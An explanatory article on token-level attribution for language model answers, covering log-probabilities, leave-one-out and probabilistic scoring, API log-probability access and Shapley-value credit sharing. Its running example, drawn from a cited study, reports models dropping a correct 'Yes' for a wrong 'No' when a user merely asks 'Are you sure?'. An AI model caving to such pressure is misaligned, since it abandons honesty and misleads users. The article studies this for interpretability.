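# Token-level attribution of language model answers: which words in a prompt push an answer up or down

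## What an attribution score says about a prompt and an answer

Token-level attribution explains the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving each word or piece of a word in the prompt a score. The score measures how far that piece raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. The technique is a branch of feature attribution, which is older than chatbots. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) explains that the name "feature attribution" comes from assigning every feature of the input a score that reflects its impact on the output. The features here are pieces of text, whereas in other fields they might be pixels or spreadsheet columns.

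People often want such scores because a model has produced a false or harmful output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes someone whose model has put an invented fact (a "hallucination") into a summary. That person needs to know whether the invention came from something in the source document or from words the model had already written, because the repair would involve a passage of the document in the first case and the way the model generates text in the second. Similarly, a safety researcher studying a harmful output needs to find which part of the input triggered it.

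Attribution is also used on answers that aren't known to be wrong. One purpose of *TracLLM*, a system for tracing answers back to passages in long inputs, is to highlight the sources behind an answer so that users have more reason to trust it. For example, someone who pastes in a forty-page contract and asks about the notice period would want some sign that the answer depended on the relevant clause and not on what contracts usually contain.

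### How a model builds an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A program splits the text into tokens before the model runs. A common word is usually one token, a rare word may be split into several, and punctuation marks are generally separate tokens. For example, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." has nine tokens, one for each of its seven words and two punctuation marks.

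The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Likely continuations are "blue", "green" and "clear", while "refrigerator" and "this" are unlikely but still get a probability. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) writes the probability of "fish" after the words "Thanks for all the" as P(fish | Thanks for all the), where the bar means "given".

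Inside the model, these probabilities begin as raw scores, one per vocabulary entry, which researchers call logits. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that all the numbers are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities sum to 1, so anything that makes "No" more probable makes at least one other token less probable.

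The program running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The part of the answer generated so far, called the generated prefix, is therefore input for the next step. Nguyen treats this double role of generated tokens, first as output and then as input, as central to the difficulties with attribution.

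### Why logarithms

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$,

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. For long enough texts, the product is too small for a computer to store, a problem called underflow. The standard remedy is to add the logarithms of the token probabilities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

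An example from Jurafsky's lecture slides shows why logarithms are useful here. A model that predicts each word only from the word before it gives the sentence "I want english food" a probability of 0.000031, whose natural logarithm is about −10.4. It gives "english" after "want" a probability of 0.0011, whose logarithm is about −6.8. So that one word accounts for roughly two thirds of the sentence's improbability, which is easier to see when adding logarithms than when multiplying probabilities.

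A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. It is 0 for a certainty, −0.69 for a probability of one half and −4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, and it is never above zero. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios of probabilities, so a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, wherever it started. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 45% to 90% are both gains of 0.69 nats, although most people would consider the second much larger.

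### A conversation in which the answer changes

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a user asks a model to reconsider. In one part of the study, they asked ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models yes-or-no questions and followed each answer, right or wrong, with a request to think again. In one example, the user asks "Is human a kind of animals?" [sic] and asks for only a yes or no. The model correctly answers "Yes". The user replies, "Are you sure about your answer? Please think carefully and answer again.", again asking for only a yes or no, and the model changes its answer to "No".

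The conversation has four parts: the original question, the first answer, the refinement prompt (the request to reconsider) and the final answer. The refinement prompt contains no argument and no facts about humans or animals, so it is unclear which part of the text produced "No".

In the formal procedure described in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the model receives the newest request at every round, together with all earlier prompts and all of its own earlier responses. The model's earlier "Yes" is therefore part of the input, and it can push the next answer up or down just as the user's words can.

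The refinement prompt couldn't have produced "No" alone, even though it is the only thing the user added, because without an earlier question "No" would have nothing to answer. The model calculated a single probability for "No" from all three earlier parts together. An easier question to answer is how much more or less probable "No" would have been with one part missing, and anyone who can run the model can measure that. Zhang and colleagues did, and found that when a model abandons a correct answer, the refinement prompt is most often the part that contributes the most.

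### Target, reference and sign

An attribution score needs a target, the output whose probability it explains. In the example the target is the token "No" in the final answer. It also needs a reference, something to stand in for the part under examination when that part is "missing". The simplest kind of score is then

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt with the reference in that part's place}).$$

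A token's attribution score is the log-probability of the target with the token in the prompt, minus the log-probability without it. A positive score means that the token makes the target more likely, and a negative score means that it makes the target less likely. Scoring a longer stretch of text, such as the whole refinement prompt, gives a sequence-level score.

Researchers use different references. Zhang and colleagues put whitespace where the text had been. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each token with the marker that normally ends a text. Neither choice is neutral, because the model reads the replacement too. A score always compares the token with a particular replacement, and a different replacement can give a different score.

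Researchers also differ over the order of subtraction. Liang and colleagues subtract the reference from the original, as in the formula above. Zhang and colleagues print the reverse, which, taken literally, gives a negative score to a word that supports the answer. But their figures use green for more positive contributions, and their discussion treats green words as the ones that drive the answer. Anyone who reuses their equation therefore has to flip the sign to match the usual convention. From here on, a positive score means that a word supports the answer.

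To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose that the model gives "No" a probability of 0.60 with the whole conversation, and that replacing each part in turn changes that probability as follows.

| Part replaced | Probability of "No" without it | Score for "No", in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| First answer | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| Refinement prompt | 0.05 | +2.48 |

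The refinement prompt makes "No" twelve times as probable, which raises its log probability by 2.48 (the natural logarithm of twelve). The first answer raises the probability of "No" slightly, and the original question lowers it.

The negative score in the first row means that this part of the prompt made the model's answer, "No", less probable. The model can still answer "No" because the final probability depends on the whole prompt, and other parts can outweigh this one. An example from Liang and colleagues shows how this could happen. A passage mentions a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question concerns "the author of the play". Both names are candidate answers, and the phrase in the question determines which role counts. If the model answers Shakespeare, the mention of Walton may well have made that answer less probable than it would have been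 in a passage with only Shakespeare's name. A method that reports only the size of each influence would list Walton among the important words without showing whether the name made the answer more or less probable.

Support and opposition also depend on the target, so a word's score is meaningful only if we say which output it is for. In the earlier made-up conversation, suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.39 with the refinement prompt and 0.94 without it (other tokens share the remaining 0.01 in both cases). The refinement prompt then scores −0.88 for "Yes" and +2.48 for "No". The signs are opposite, as one would expect when two answers compete, but the sizes differ because the probability of "No" grew twelvefold while that of "Yes" fell by a little more than half.

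### Influence is not truth

Humans are animals, so "No" is wrong, but the attribution score doesn't measure correctness, which has to be checked against outside facts. The formula uses only the model's probabilities and would work the same way if the final answer had been "Yes" or if the question had no correct answer. A high positive score for the refinement prompt therefore doesn't mean that the prompt is misleading, just as a high positive score for the word "animals" on a correct "Yes" wouldn't show that the model had reasoned soundly about biology. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes isolating the inputs that influenced an output from justifying the output.

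The score also applies to only one model and one prompt. Another model may respond quite differently to the same request, and the same model may respond differently if the question before the request changes. Attribution can explain why "No" had a probability of 0.60, but not why "No" came up in a particular run. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the made-up model above would still answer "Yes" in about four runs out of ten.

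### Ways of computing the scores

Three families of methods produce attribution scores. Removal methods, also called perturbation methods, delete, mask or replace a piece of the prompt and measure how the target's probability changes. Credit-sharing methods repeat the removal with many combinations of pieces and divide the total effect among the pieces. The best known, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group has earned together. Tracing methods follow each token's influence through the network's internal calculations, for example by computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the token. They generally need access to the inside of the model. Companies that sell a model only as an online service don't provide that access.

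## Removing a token and measuring the change

The simplest removal method, leave-one-out, is to take one piece out of the prompt, keep everything else the same, and measure how the probability of the answer changes. The score is the subtraction from the previous section, and researchers call it the leave-one-out effect. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to put in place of the missing piece.

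### The procedure

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store its answer.
2. Compute the log-probability of the stored answer, given the full prompt.
3. Replace one token or sequence with the reference.
4. Compute the log-probability of the same stored answer, given the changed prompt.
5. Subtract the second log-probability from the first.

Then put the missing piece back and go on to the next one.

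In step 4, the program feeds the stored answer to the model token by token and reads off the probability of each one. The model mustn't write a new answer, because without the refinement prompt it might answer "Yes", which would be a different target. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses the stored answer even when it came from a random draw, so randomness affects which answer is explained but not the score.

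In the made-up conversation about humans and animals, these steps gave the whole refinement prompt an effect of about +2.5 nats. The same steps can measure the effect of a single word. In another invented example, replacing only "carefully" in the refinement prompt raises the probability of "No" from 0.60 to 0.75. The word's effect is therefore −0.22 nats, meaning it makes "No" less likely even though the prompt as a whole makes "No" much more likely. Scores for single words generally don't add up to the score for the whole sequence, because words can duplicate or depend on each other.

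Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for each piece, plus one for the full prompt. A 40-token conversation takes 41 runs, which is little compute. Scoring every token in the forty-page contract from the previous section would take more than 20,000 runs, so it makes sense to score clauses or paragraphs first.

Very small effects may be noise. Shilpika and colleagues point out that graphics processors can give slightly different log-probabilities for identical text, because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Scoring the unchanged prompt several times shows how large these differences are, and effects of about that size are best ignored.

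### What to put in the gap

Consider the word "sure" in "Are you sure about your answer?" There are several ways to take it out.

| Reference | What the model reads | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Are you about your answer? | Later words move forward and the grammar breaks |
| Whitespace | Are you (blank) about your answer? | The gap is unusual, and the text may split into tokens differently |
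| A mask | Are you (mask) about your answer? | The symbol may mean little to this model |
| An end-of-text marker | Are you (end of text) about your answer? | The marker belongs after a finished text |
| Another word | Are you happy about your answer? | The new word has a meaning of its own |

Deleting a token shifts every later token by one position, and models use position in their calculations. Replacing it with another single token avoids the shift but still gives the model unusual input. A mask token works better for some older language models, which were trained to fill in masked words, than for a chatbot trained to write from left to right, whose training may not have included any masks. Chatbots are trained on text with end-of-text markers, but a marker in the middle of a question may make the model process the earlier words as part of a different document.

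Substitute words keep the sentence grammatical, but the score then depends on the substitute. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.60 with "sure", 0.56 with "certain", 0.30 with a blank and 0.24 with "happy". The score for "sure" is then +0.07 relative to "certain", +0.69 relative to the blank and +0.92 relative to "happy". All three scores are correct, but they measure different changes. Replacing "sure" with "certain" keeps the same doubt in different words, while replacing it with "happy" turns a question about confidence into one about feelings. A score is therefore hard to interpret if it is published without its reference.

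Deleting a word can also garble the prompt. A model learns its probabilities mostly from text that people wrote to be read, so a garbled prompt can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the lost information. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability of "No" from 0.60 to 0.40 and the probability of "Yes" from 0.39 to 0.26, and that the lost probability goes to tokens such as "Sorry" and "I", which might begin a request for clarification. The word then has a score of +0.41 for both answers. The score for "No" would look like support for "No" if it were read alone, but the deletion has made a direct answer less likely without changing the balance between "Yes" and "No".

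One check that takes little compute is to score both answers and subtract one score from the other. In this example the difference is zero, so the word didn't favour either answer. The check can't detect every problem of this kind, because a garbled sentence might also make one of the answers more likely.

Shilpika and colleagues also mention the risk that deletion can produce text unlike the model's training text, which they call a distribution shift. They note that many programs use a replacement token for this reason, to keep the length or tokenization stable. That solves the problem of position, but a person still wouldn't write a sentence with a marker in the middle.

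### From fixed references to plausible ones

Software for removing and replacing tokens has existed for several years. By 2020, Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, had helped standardise attribution methods, and in 2023 Miglani and colleagues described tools for using it with generative language models. Zhang and colleagues name the 2023 work as one of two inspirations for PACT, the removal method in their study of refinement prompts.

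ReAgent, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, deals with strange inputs by replacing tokens with plausible alternatives. It does this many times and combines the resulting changes in the target's probability. The scores depend on the number of trials and the share of tokens replaced, both of which the user has to choose.

Plausible replacements haven't always produced better rankings. Liang and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. One test removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the stored response lost probability. A plain perturbation method did better than ReAgent on 12 of the 13 tasks, and the researchers' own method, DeltaTrace, did better than both on all 13. On HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from different passages, the scores were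 0.133 for plain perturbation, 0.145 for ReAgent and 0.028 for DeltaTrace (lower is better). These results depend partly on how the test removes tokens, so they don't show which reference is best.

### Averaging over every token that could have been there

Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single replacement. In their method, the slot stays in the prompt but the token in it is unknown, so it could be anything in the vocabulary. They average the probability of the answer over all the possibilities, giving more weight to tokens that fit the surrounding text. The score for the token in position $\mu$ is

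$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v B(v)\, p(r \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ in position } \mu)}$$

where $r$ is the stored response, $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $B(v)$ is the weight of token $v$. This is still a log-probability with the token minus a log-probability without it. The difference is that "without it" now means an average over tokens that might have been there.

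The weights need some work, because a language model gives the probability of a token from the text before it, whereas $B(v)$ also has to take account of the text after it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, provides the missing step:

$$B(v) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{before}) \times p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, v)}{\sum_w p(w \mid \text{before}) \times p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)}$$

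For each candidate, the program uses the model to compute how likely the candidate is after the earlier text and how likely the later text is once the candidate is in place, then multiplies the two probabilities. It divides each product by the total over all candidates so that the weights add up to one.

Here is a made-up example for the slot in "Are you ... about your answer?", with only three candidates.

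| Candidate | Probability after the earlier text | Probability of the later text | Weight | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| certain | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| happy | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

"Happy" is almost as likely as "sure" after "Are you", but it fits the rest of the prompt badly, so it gets little weight. The weighted average probability of "No" is 0.57, and the score for "sure" is log(0.60/0.57), or about +0.05.

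That is far below the +0.69 from the blank, because most of the average comes from "sure" itself. The real token is one of the candidates, so the denominator is at least the real token's weight times the numerator, and the score can't exceed the negative logarithm of that weight. For "sure", the maximum score is 0.25 nats, however much the answer depends on the word's meaning.

The probabilistic score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. If the neighbouring words make a token easy to guess, its score will be close to zero even if the model would answer differently with another word there. This is reasonable to measure, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether a word mattered.

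A near-zero score can also mean that the token is irrelevant. To separate the two cases, Shilpika and colleagues calculate the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the weight and highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. When the score is near zero, low entropy means that the token is predictable from the context, while high entropy means that many tokens would fit and the choice makes little difference to the answer.

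A negative score means the answer would have been more likely, on average, if the token were unknown. In that case, the alternatives the model ranks highest can suggest a better wording for the prompt.

### Cost and results

Shilpika and colleagues sum over the entire vocabulary without approximation, which is about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and about 260,000 for Gemma 3. A 40-token prompt therefore requires roughly two million replacements with GPT-2 and ten million with Gemma 3, compared with 41 runs for leave-one-out. They ran the calculations on a supercomputer's graphics processors.

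They suggest that future versions could save time by including only the most probable tokens. This would probably work well in many cases, but choosing those tokens isn't easy. A shortlist based only on the earlier text could miss a token that looks unlikely at that point but fits best once the later text is known.

The experiments covered eight models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, and seven prompts adapted from standard benchmarks. Some prompts were stories to continue, and others were questions, including one with a false premise ("What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?"). For each model and prompt, the team examined two responses. One was generated by always taking the most probable token, and the other was the most frequent of 500 randomly sampled responses.

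Labels such as "Question" and "Sentence" tended to get high scores when they were single tokens, but the scores were lower when a model's tokenizer split a label in two. In a coloured display of token scores, a word can therefore look less important because its influence is spread over several tokens.

In the most informative case, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a passage about the Cassini space probe, followed by a question about its launch date. The model gave the right year, 1997, but its response was muddled, repeating the year and drifting into remarks about grammar. The second token of "Passage", "age", had a negative score, and the model's most probable alternative was "entence". Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the response more coherent. Replacing only the second token, which produced the nonsense word "Passentence", gave the same improvement. The case shows that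 a negative score can identify a token worth replacing, and that a replacement can be probable under the model without forming a real word with the text around it.

In another check, the team replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives and had the models respond again. Replacing tokens with strongly positive or negative scores generally produced more varied responses. This is good evidence that the score tracks sensitivity to wording, though both the score and the replacements come from the same model's probabilities.

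Entropy was usually low where the scores were close to zero, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models. Shilpika and colleagues interpreted this exception as a sign that those two models had learned the distribution of text less well. That is plausible, but results from two old models are weak evidence that the pattern can be used to test training quality in general.

They also compared their score with five other methods on six of the models, using four measures of faithfulness. In most cases it was better than the others or close to them. The tests used only seven prompts and no model above two billion parameters, so they show that the method can work, but not that it is worth the computation on a large model. Its most practical use may be the one they suggest, as a benchmark for setting up faster methods, because the user doesn't have to choose a replacement word or a number of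 trials.

### When the model is behind an interface

All these calculations are straightforward for someone who runs the model locally and can read every probability. But many of the best-known models are available only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt over the internet and returns the generated text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, but usually only a few.

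OpenAI's chat completions API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. That is often enough for a yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues used the top 20 to score ChatGPT's answers, but they could only score answers of one token. To score the second token of a stored answer, they would have had to make the model continue from the stored first token, and they couldn't specify a partial answer. The probabilistic score is even harder to compute through such an API because it also requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt.

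If the target isn't among the 20 listed tokens, its exact probability is unknown, but it can't be higher than that of the twentieth token. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt and disappears from the list when we replace the refinement prompt, and the twentieth token now has a probability of 0.001. The effect is at least log(0.60/0.001), or 6.4 nats. The target's probability also can't exceed the probability left over after adding up the 20. If they add up to 0.9995, "No" can have at most 0.0005, and the effect is at least 7.1 nats.

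If "No" is missing from the list only for the full prompt, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the effect. If it is missing both times, even the sign is unknown. Dropping all incomplete cases from a study would be a mistake, because the effect is often very large when a target falls out of the list.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities in late 2026

Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the newest models, particularly those that write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two don't offer log-probabilities. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has since released.

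OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview, according to a participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a discussion on the company's developer forum.

Documented support doesn't always work, either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another discussion on that forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could get the log-probability of the token the model picked, but some models returned a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

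Attribution is still possible when the model returns a log-probability only for the token it picks, but it can take many requests. The user repeats the request until the model answers "No" and then reads the log-probability. If "No" has a probability of 0.05, this takes 20 attempts on average.

Google's guide for developers, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, recommends log-probabilities for purposes such as checking how well documents support an answer. But users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 that worked one day and failed the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

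Accounts differ on whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return log-probabilities. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash did, while a user in the other discussion had lost them on 2.5 as well. The forum reply concerns only the 3.X models, not Gemini 4 Argon, which Google has since released, in October 2026.

### Counting answers instead

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can estimate the probability of an answer by running the prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears. If the model answers "No" in 77 of 128 runs, the estimate is 0.60. The researcher then repeats this with the changed prompt and takes the difference of the logarithms as before. OpenAI's chat completion API allows up to 128 answers per request, which makes this fairly convenient on models that support the option.

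Counting works well for large effects. With 128 runs of each prompt and true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, the estimated effect would be about 2.5 nats with a standard error of roughly 0.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second prompt, because we would expect it to produce only six or seven "No" answers.

Small effects require many more answers. To measure a single word's effect of 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.025 nats, we would need around 2,300 answers to each version of the prompt.

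If "No" never appears in 128 runs, the logarithm of its estimated probability is undefined, but we can still say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 2.3%. If "No" had a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt, the effect is therefore at least 3.2 nats.

Each run of a reasoning model includes a new chain of reasoning, so counting answers across runs estimates the overall chance of ending at "No", while a log-probability for the final token would apply only to the particular reasoning before it.

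The program's sampling settings also affect the count. Temperature makes the draw more or less random by flattening or sharpening the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. With a top-p of 0.98, a token in the least likely 2% may never appear, no matter how many times we ask.

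Researchers can't always control these settings. OpenAI tells developers to remove both from requests to GPT-6 models when reasoning is on. Citing Google's migration guide, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept both settings but ignore them. In these cases, repeated sampling estimates how often the commercial service gives an answer, which may differ from the probability the model computed. This frequency may be more useful to someone who wants to know how the service behaves, but it isn't directly comparable with a score from a model whose probabilities are fully visible.

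## Dividing credit among words that act together

Leave-one-out scores are easy to interpret when each word affects the answer independently. But words in a prompt often work together, and then removing one word at a time gives misleading scores. Two phrases may make the same request, so that either one is enough, or two words may have no effect until they appear together.

### Redundant words and jointly necessary words

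Suppose only two words in a prompt, A and B, affect the answer. Let v(S) be the number of nats that a set of words S adds to the target's log-probability, compared with a prompt missing both words. Then v(nothing) is 0, v(A) is the gain with only A in the prompt, and v(AB) is the gain with both.

If the words are redundant, either one alone adds 2 nats, and both together also add 2. "Sure" and "certain" in "Are you sure? Are you certain?" might behave like this. Removing "sure" leaves "certain" in place, so v is still 2 and the leave-one-out effect of "sure" is 0. The effect of "certain" is 0 for the same reason. These scores make both words look irrelevant, although removing both would lower v by 2 nats.

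If the words are jointly necessary, v is 2 nats when both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word loses all 2 nats, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 2. These scores add up to 4, twice what the pair contributes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise depends on having "never" and "fails" together.

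A model's earlier answer in a conversation is often redundant, because the model can work it out again from the question. This may partly explain why, when a model kept a correct answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the first answer was never the largest contributor.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. To apply it to a prompt, start with all the words missing and put them back one at a time, each in its original place. Each word gets credit for the change in v when it returns. That credit depends on which words are already back, so the rule averages it over every possible order of return:

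$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{words before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{words before } i) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $n!$ is the number of possible orders. Two words have two orders. When the words are redundant, the first to return gets 2 and the second gets 0. When they are jointly necessary, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2. In both cases, each word averages 1 over the two orders.

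Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties. The scores add up to the total effect, v(everything) minus v(nothing). Two words that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same score. A word that never changes v gets zero. Finally, if v is the sum of two other measures, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two. This last property helps compare answers, because a word's Shapley value for "No" minus its value for "Yes" is its value for the difference between the two log-probabilities.

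The Shapley value corrects the totals, but it gives the same scores to opposite mechanisms. Someone editing the prompt would want to know the difference, since deleting one redundant word changes nothing and deleting one jointly necessary word removes the whole effect. The pairwise interaction tells them apart:

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{nothing})$$

| | Redundant | Jointly necessary |
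|---|---|---|
| v with A alone, B alone, both | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Interaction | −2 | +2 |

The interaction is negative when the words' combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects, positive when it is greater, and zero when the two are equal.

Comparing two measurements for each word can also reveal interactions, with less computation. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, reports each word's Shapley value along with its effect when it is the only word present and the loss when it is the only word missing. With two words, the loss minus the effect is exactly the interaction. In a longer prompt, a difference between them shows that the word interacts with other words, but not which ones.

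Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, give a piece of text credit only for information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. They describe someone asking for directions to a café. Two people say to turn left and a third says something else. In their view, the first person should get the credit for the left turn and the second, who only repeats the advice, almost none. But they prove that their formula gives exact duplicates zero each, so the first person would get nothing either. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged, which can't be true if the added text copies a piece that had a positive score. Their score is better suited to finding text that a user could delete than to finding what produced an answer.

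### Scores for whole sentences

The same problem affects sentences. In the made-up conversation about humans and animals, replacing the whole refinement prompt lowered the probability of "No" from 0.60 to 0.05. Suppose we also replace its two main sentences separately.

| Part replaced | Probability of "No" without it | Score for "No", in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure about your answer?" | 0.53 | +0.12 |
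| "Please think carefully and answer again." | 0.52 | +0.14 |
| The whole refinement prompt | 0.05 | +2.48 |

Either sentence of the refinement prompt is enough to make the model reconsider, so their separate scores add up to only about a tenth of their joint effect. The choice of segments also changes the ranking. The model's first answer, which scores +0.18, ranks above each sentence scored separately but far below the two scored together.

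Leave-one-out scores can be added when the pieces don't interact, which we can check by removing the pieces together and comparing the effect with the sum. Shapley values for all the words always add up to the total effect. But the sum for only some of the words, such as those in one sentence, is a share of that total, not the effect of removing the sentence, and it may differ from the score the sentence would get as a single piece. Suppose three words together add 3 nats, and removing any one of them removes the whole effect. Each word gets a Shapley value of 1. If we merge two of them into a phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get 1.5, so the merged words go from 2 nats between them to 1.5, although the model and the prompt are the same. This doesn't happen if words interact only in pairs. The best way to measure what a whole refinement prompt contributes is therefore to treat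 it as one piece from the start.

Length also matters when comparing sequences. Mohammadi asked models to choose between two flights, one costing $200 and taking five hours, the other costing $350 and taking two. The question has 49 pieces, mostly single words, and four of them are prices or travel times. If all 49 had scores of the same size, those four would get 8.2% of the credit. Even if each of the four had ten times the score of every other piece, they would get only 47%. For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, they got 11.2%, so their scores were on average about 1.4 times as large as those of the other pieces.

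Dividing by length instead favors short sentences. A long question with one decisive word would get a low average, and a two-word sentence could easily score higher. It makes sense to report the total and the length together. If the total keeps the signs, it can be near zero for a sentence whose words push strongly in opposite directions.

To measure how much the grouping matters, Mohammadi divided the same 16 flight questions in three ways and calculated the share of the prices and travel times for another model, Qwen 3.8 27B.

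| Pieces | Number | Median share of prices and travel times |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| The four values, and everything else merged | 5 | 64.7% |

In the ten-piece version, a price's score also includes credit for neighbouring words. In the five-piece version, positive and negative scores cancel inside the merged remainder. So the prices and travel times can look like a minor influence or the main one, depending on how the researcher splits the prompt before running the model.

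### Sampling orders and subsets

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible subset of the pieces. A 40-token conversation has about a trillion subsets, so researchers use a sample of them.

One way to estimate the credits is to draw random orders. Mohammadi used 1,000 orders for each flight question, which took up to 50,000 runs. To check the accuracy, Mohammadi compared sampled and exact values for the ten-piece version of one question, which has only 1,024 subsets. The largest error was 0.21 with 100 orders, 0.071 with 1,000 and 0.025 with 10,000, so using ten times as many orders reduced the error to about a third. Adding up to the right total is no evidence that the scores are accurate, because the credits from even a single random order add up to that total.

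Another way is to draw random subsets and fit a formula to the results. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, which fits one number per piece so that, for each subset, the numbers for the pieces present add up as closely as possible to v. Subsets with almost no pieces or almost all of them get the most weight. With these weights, fitting over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values.

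*TokenSHAP* (2024) has the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and compares the new response's vocabulary with the original's. This works without log-probabilities, but the resulting scores show how words affect the similarity of the responses, not the probability of a particular answer.

### ContextCite

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing answers to passages in long inputs, needs far fewer runs.

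1. Split the input into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the input, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each version and compute the probability $p$ of the stored answer.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, unlike a probability.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
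6. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have taken 99. This is possible because most sentences usually have little effect on a given statement. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

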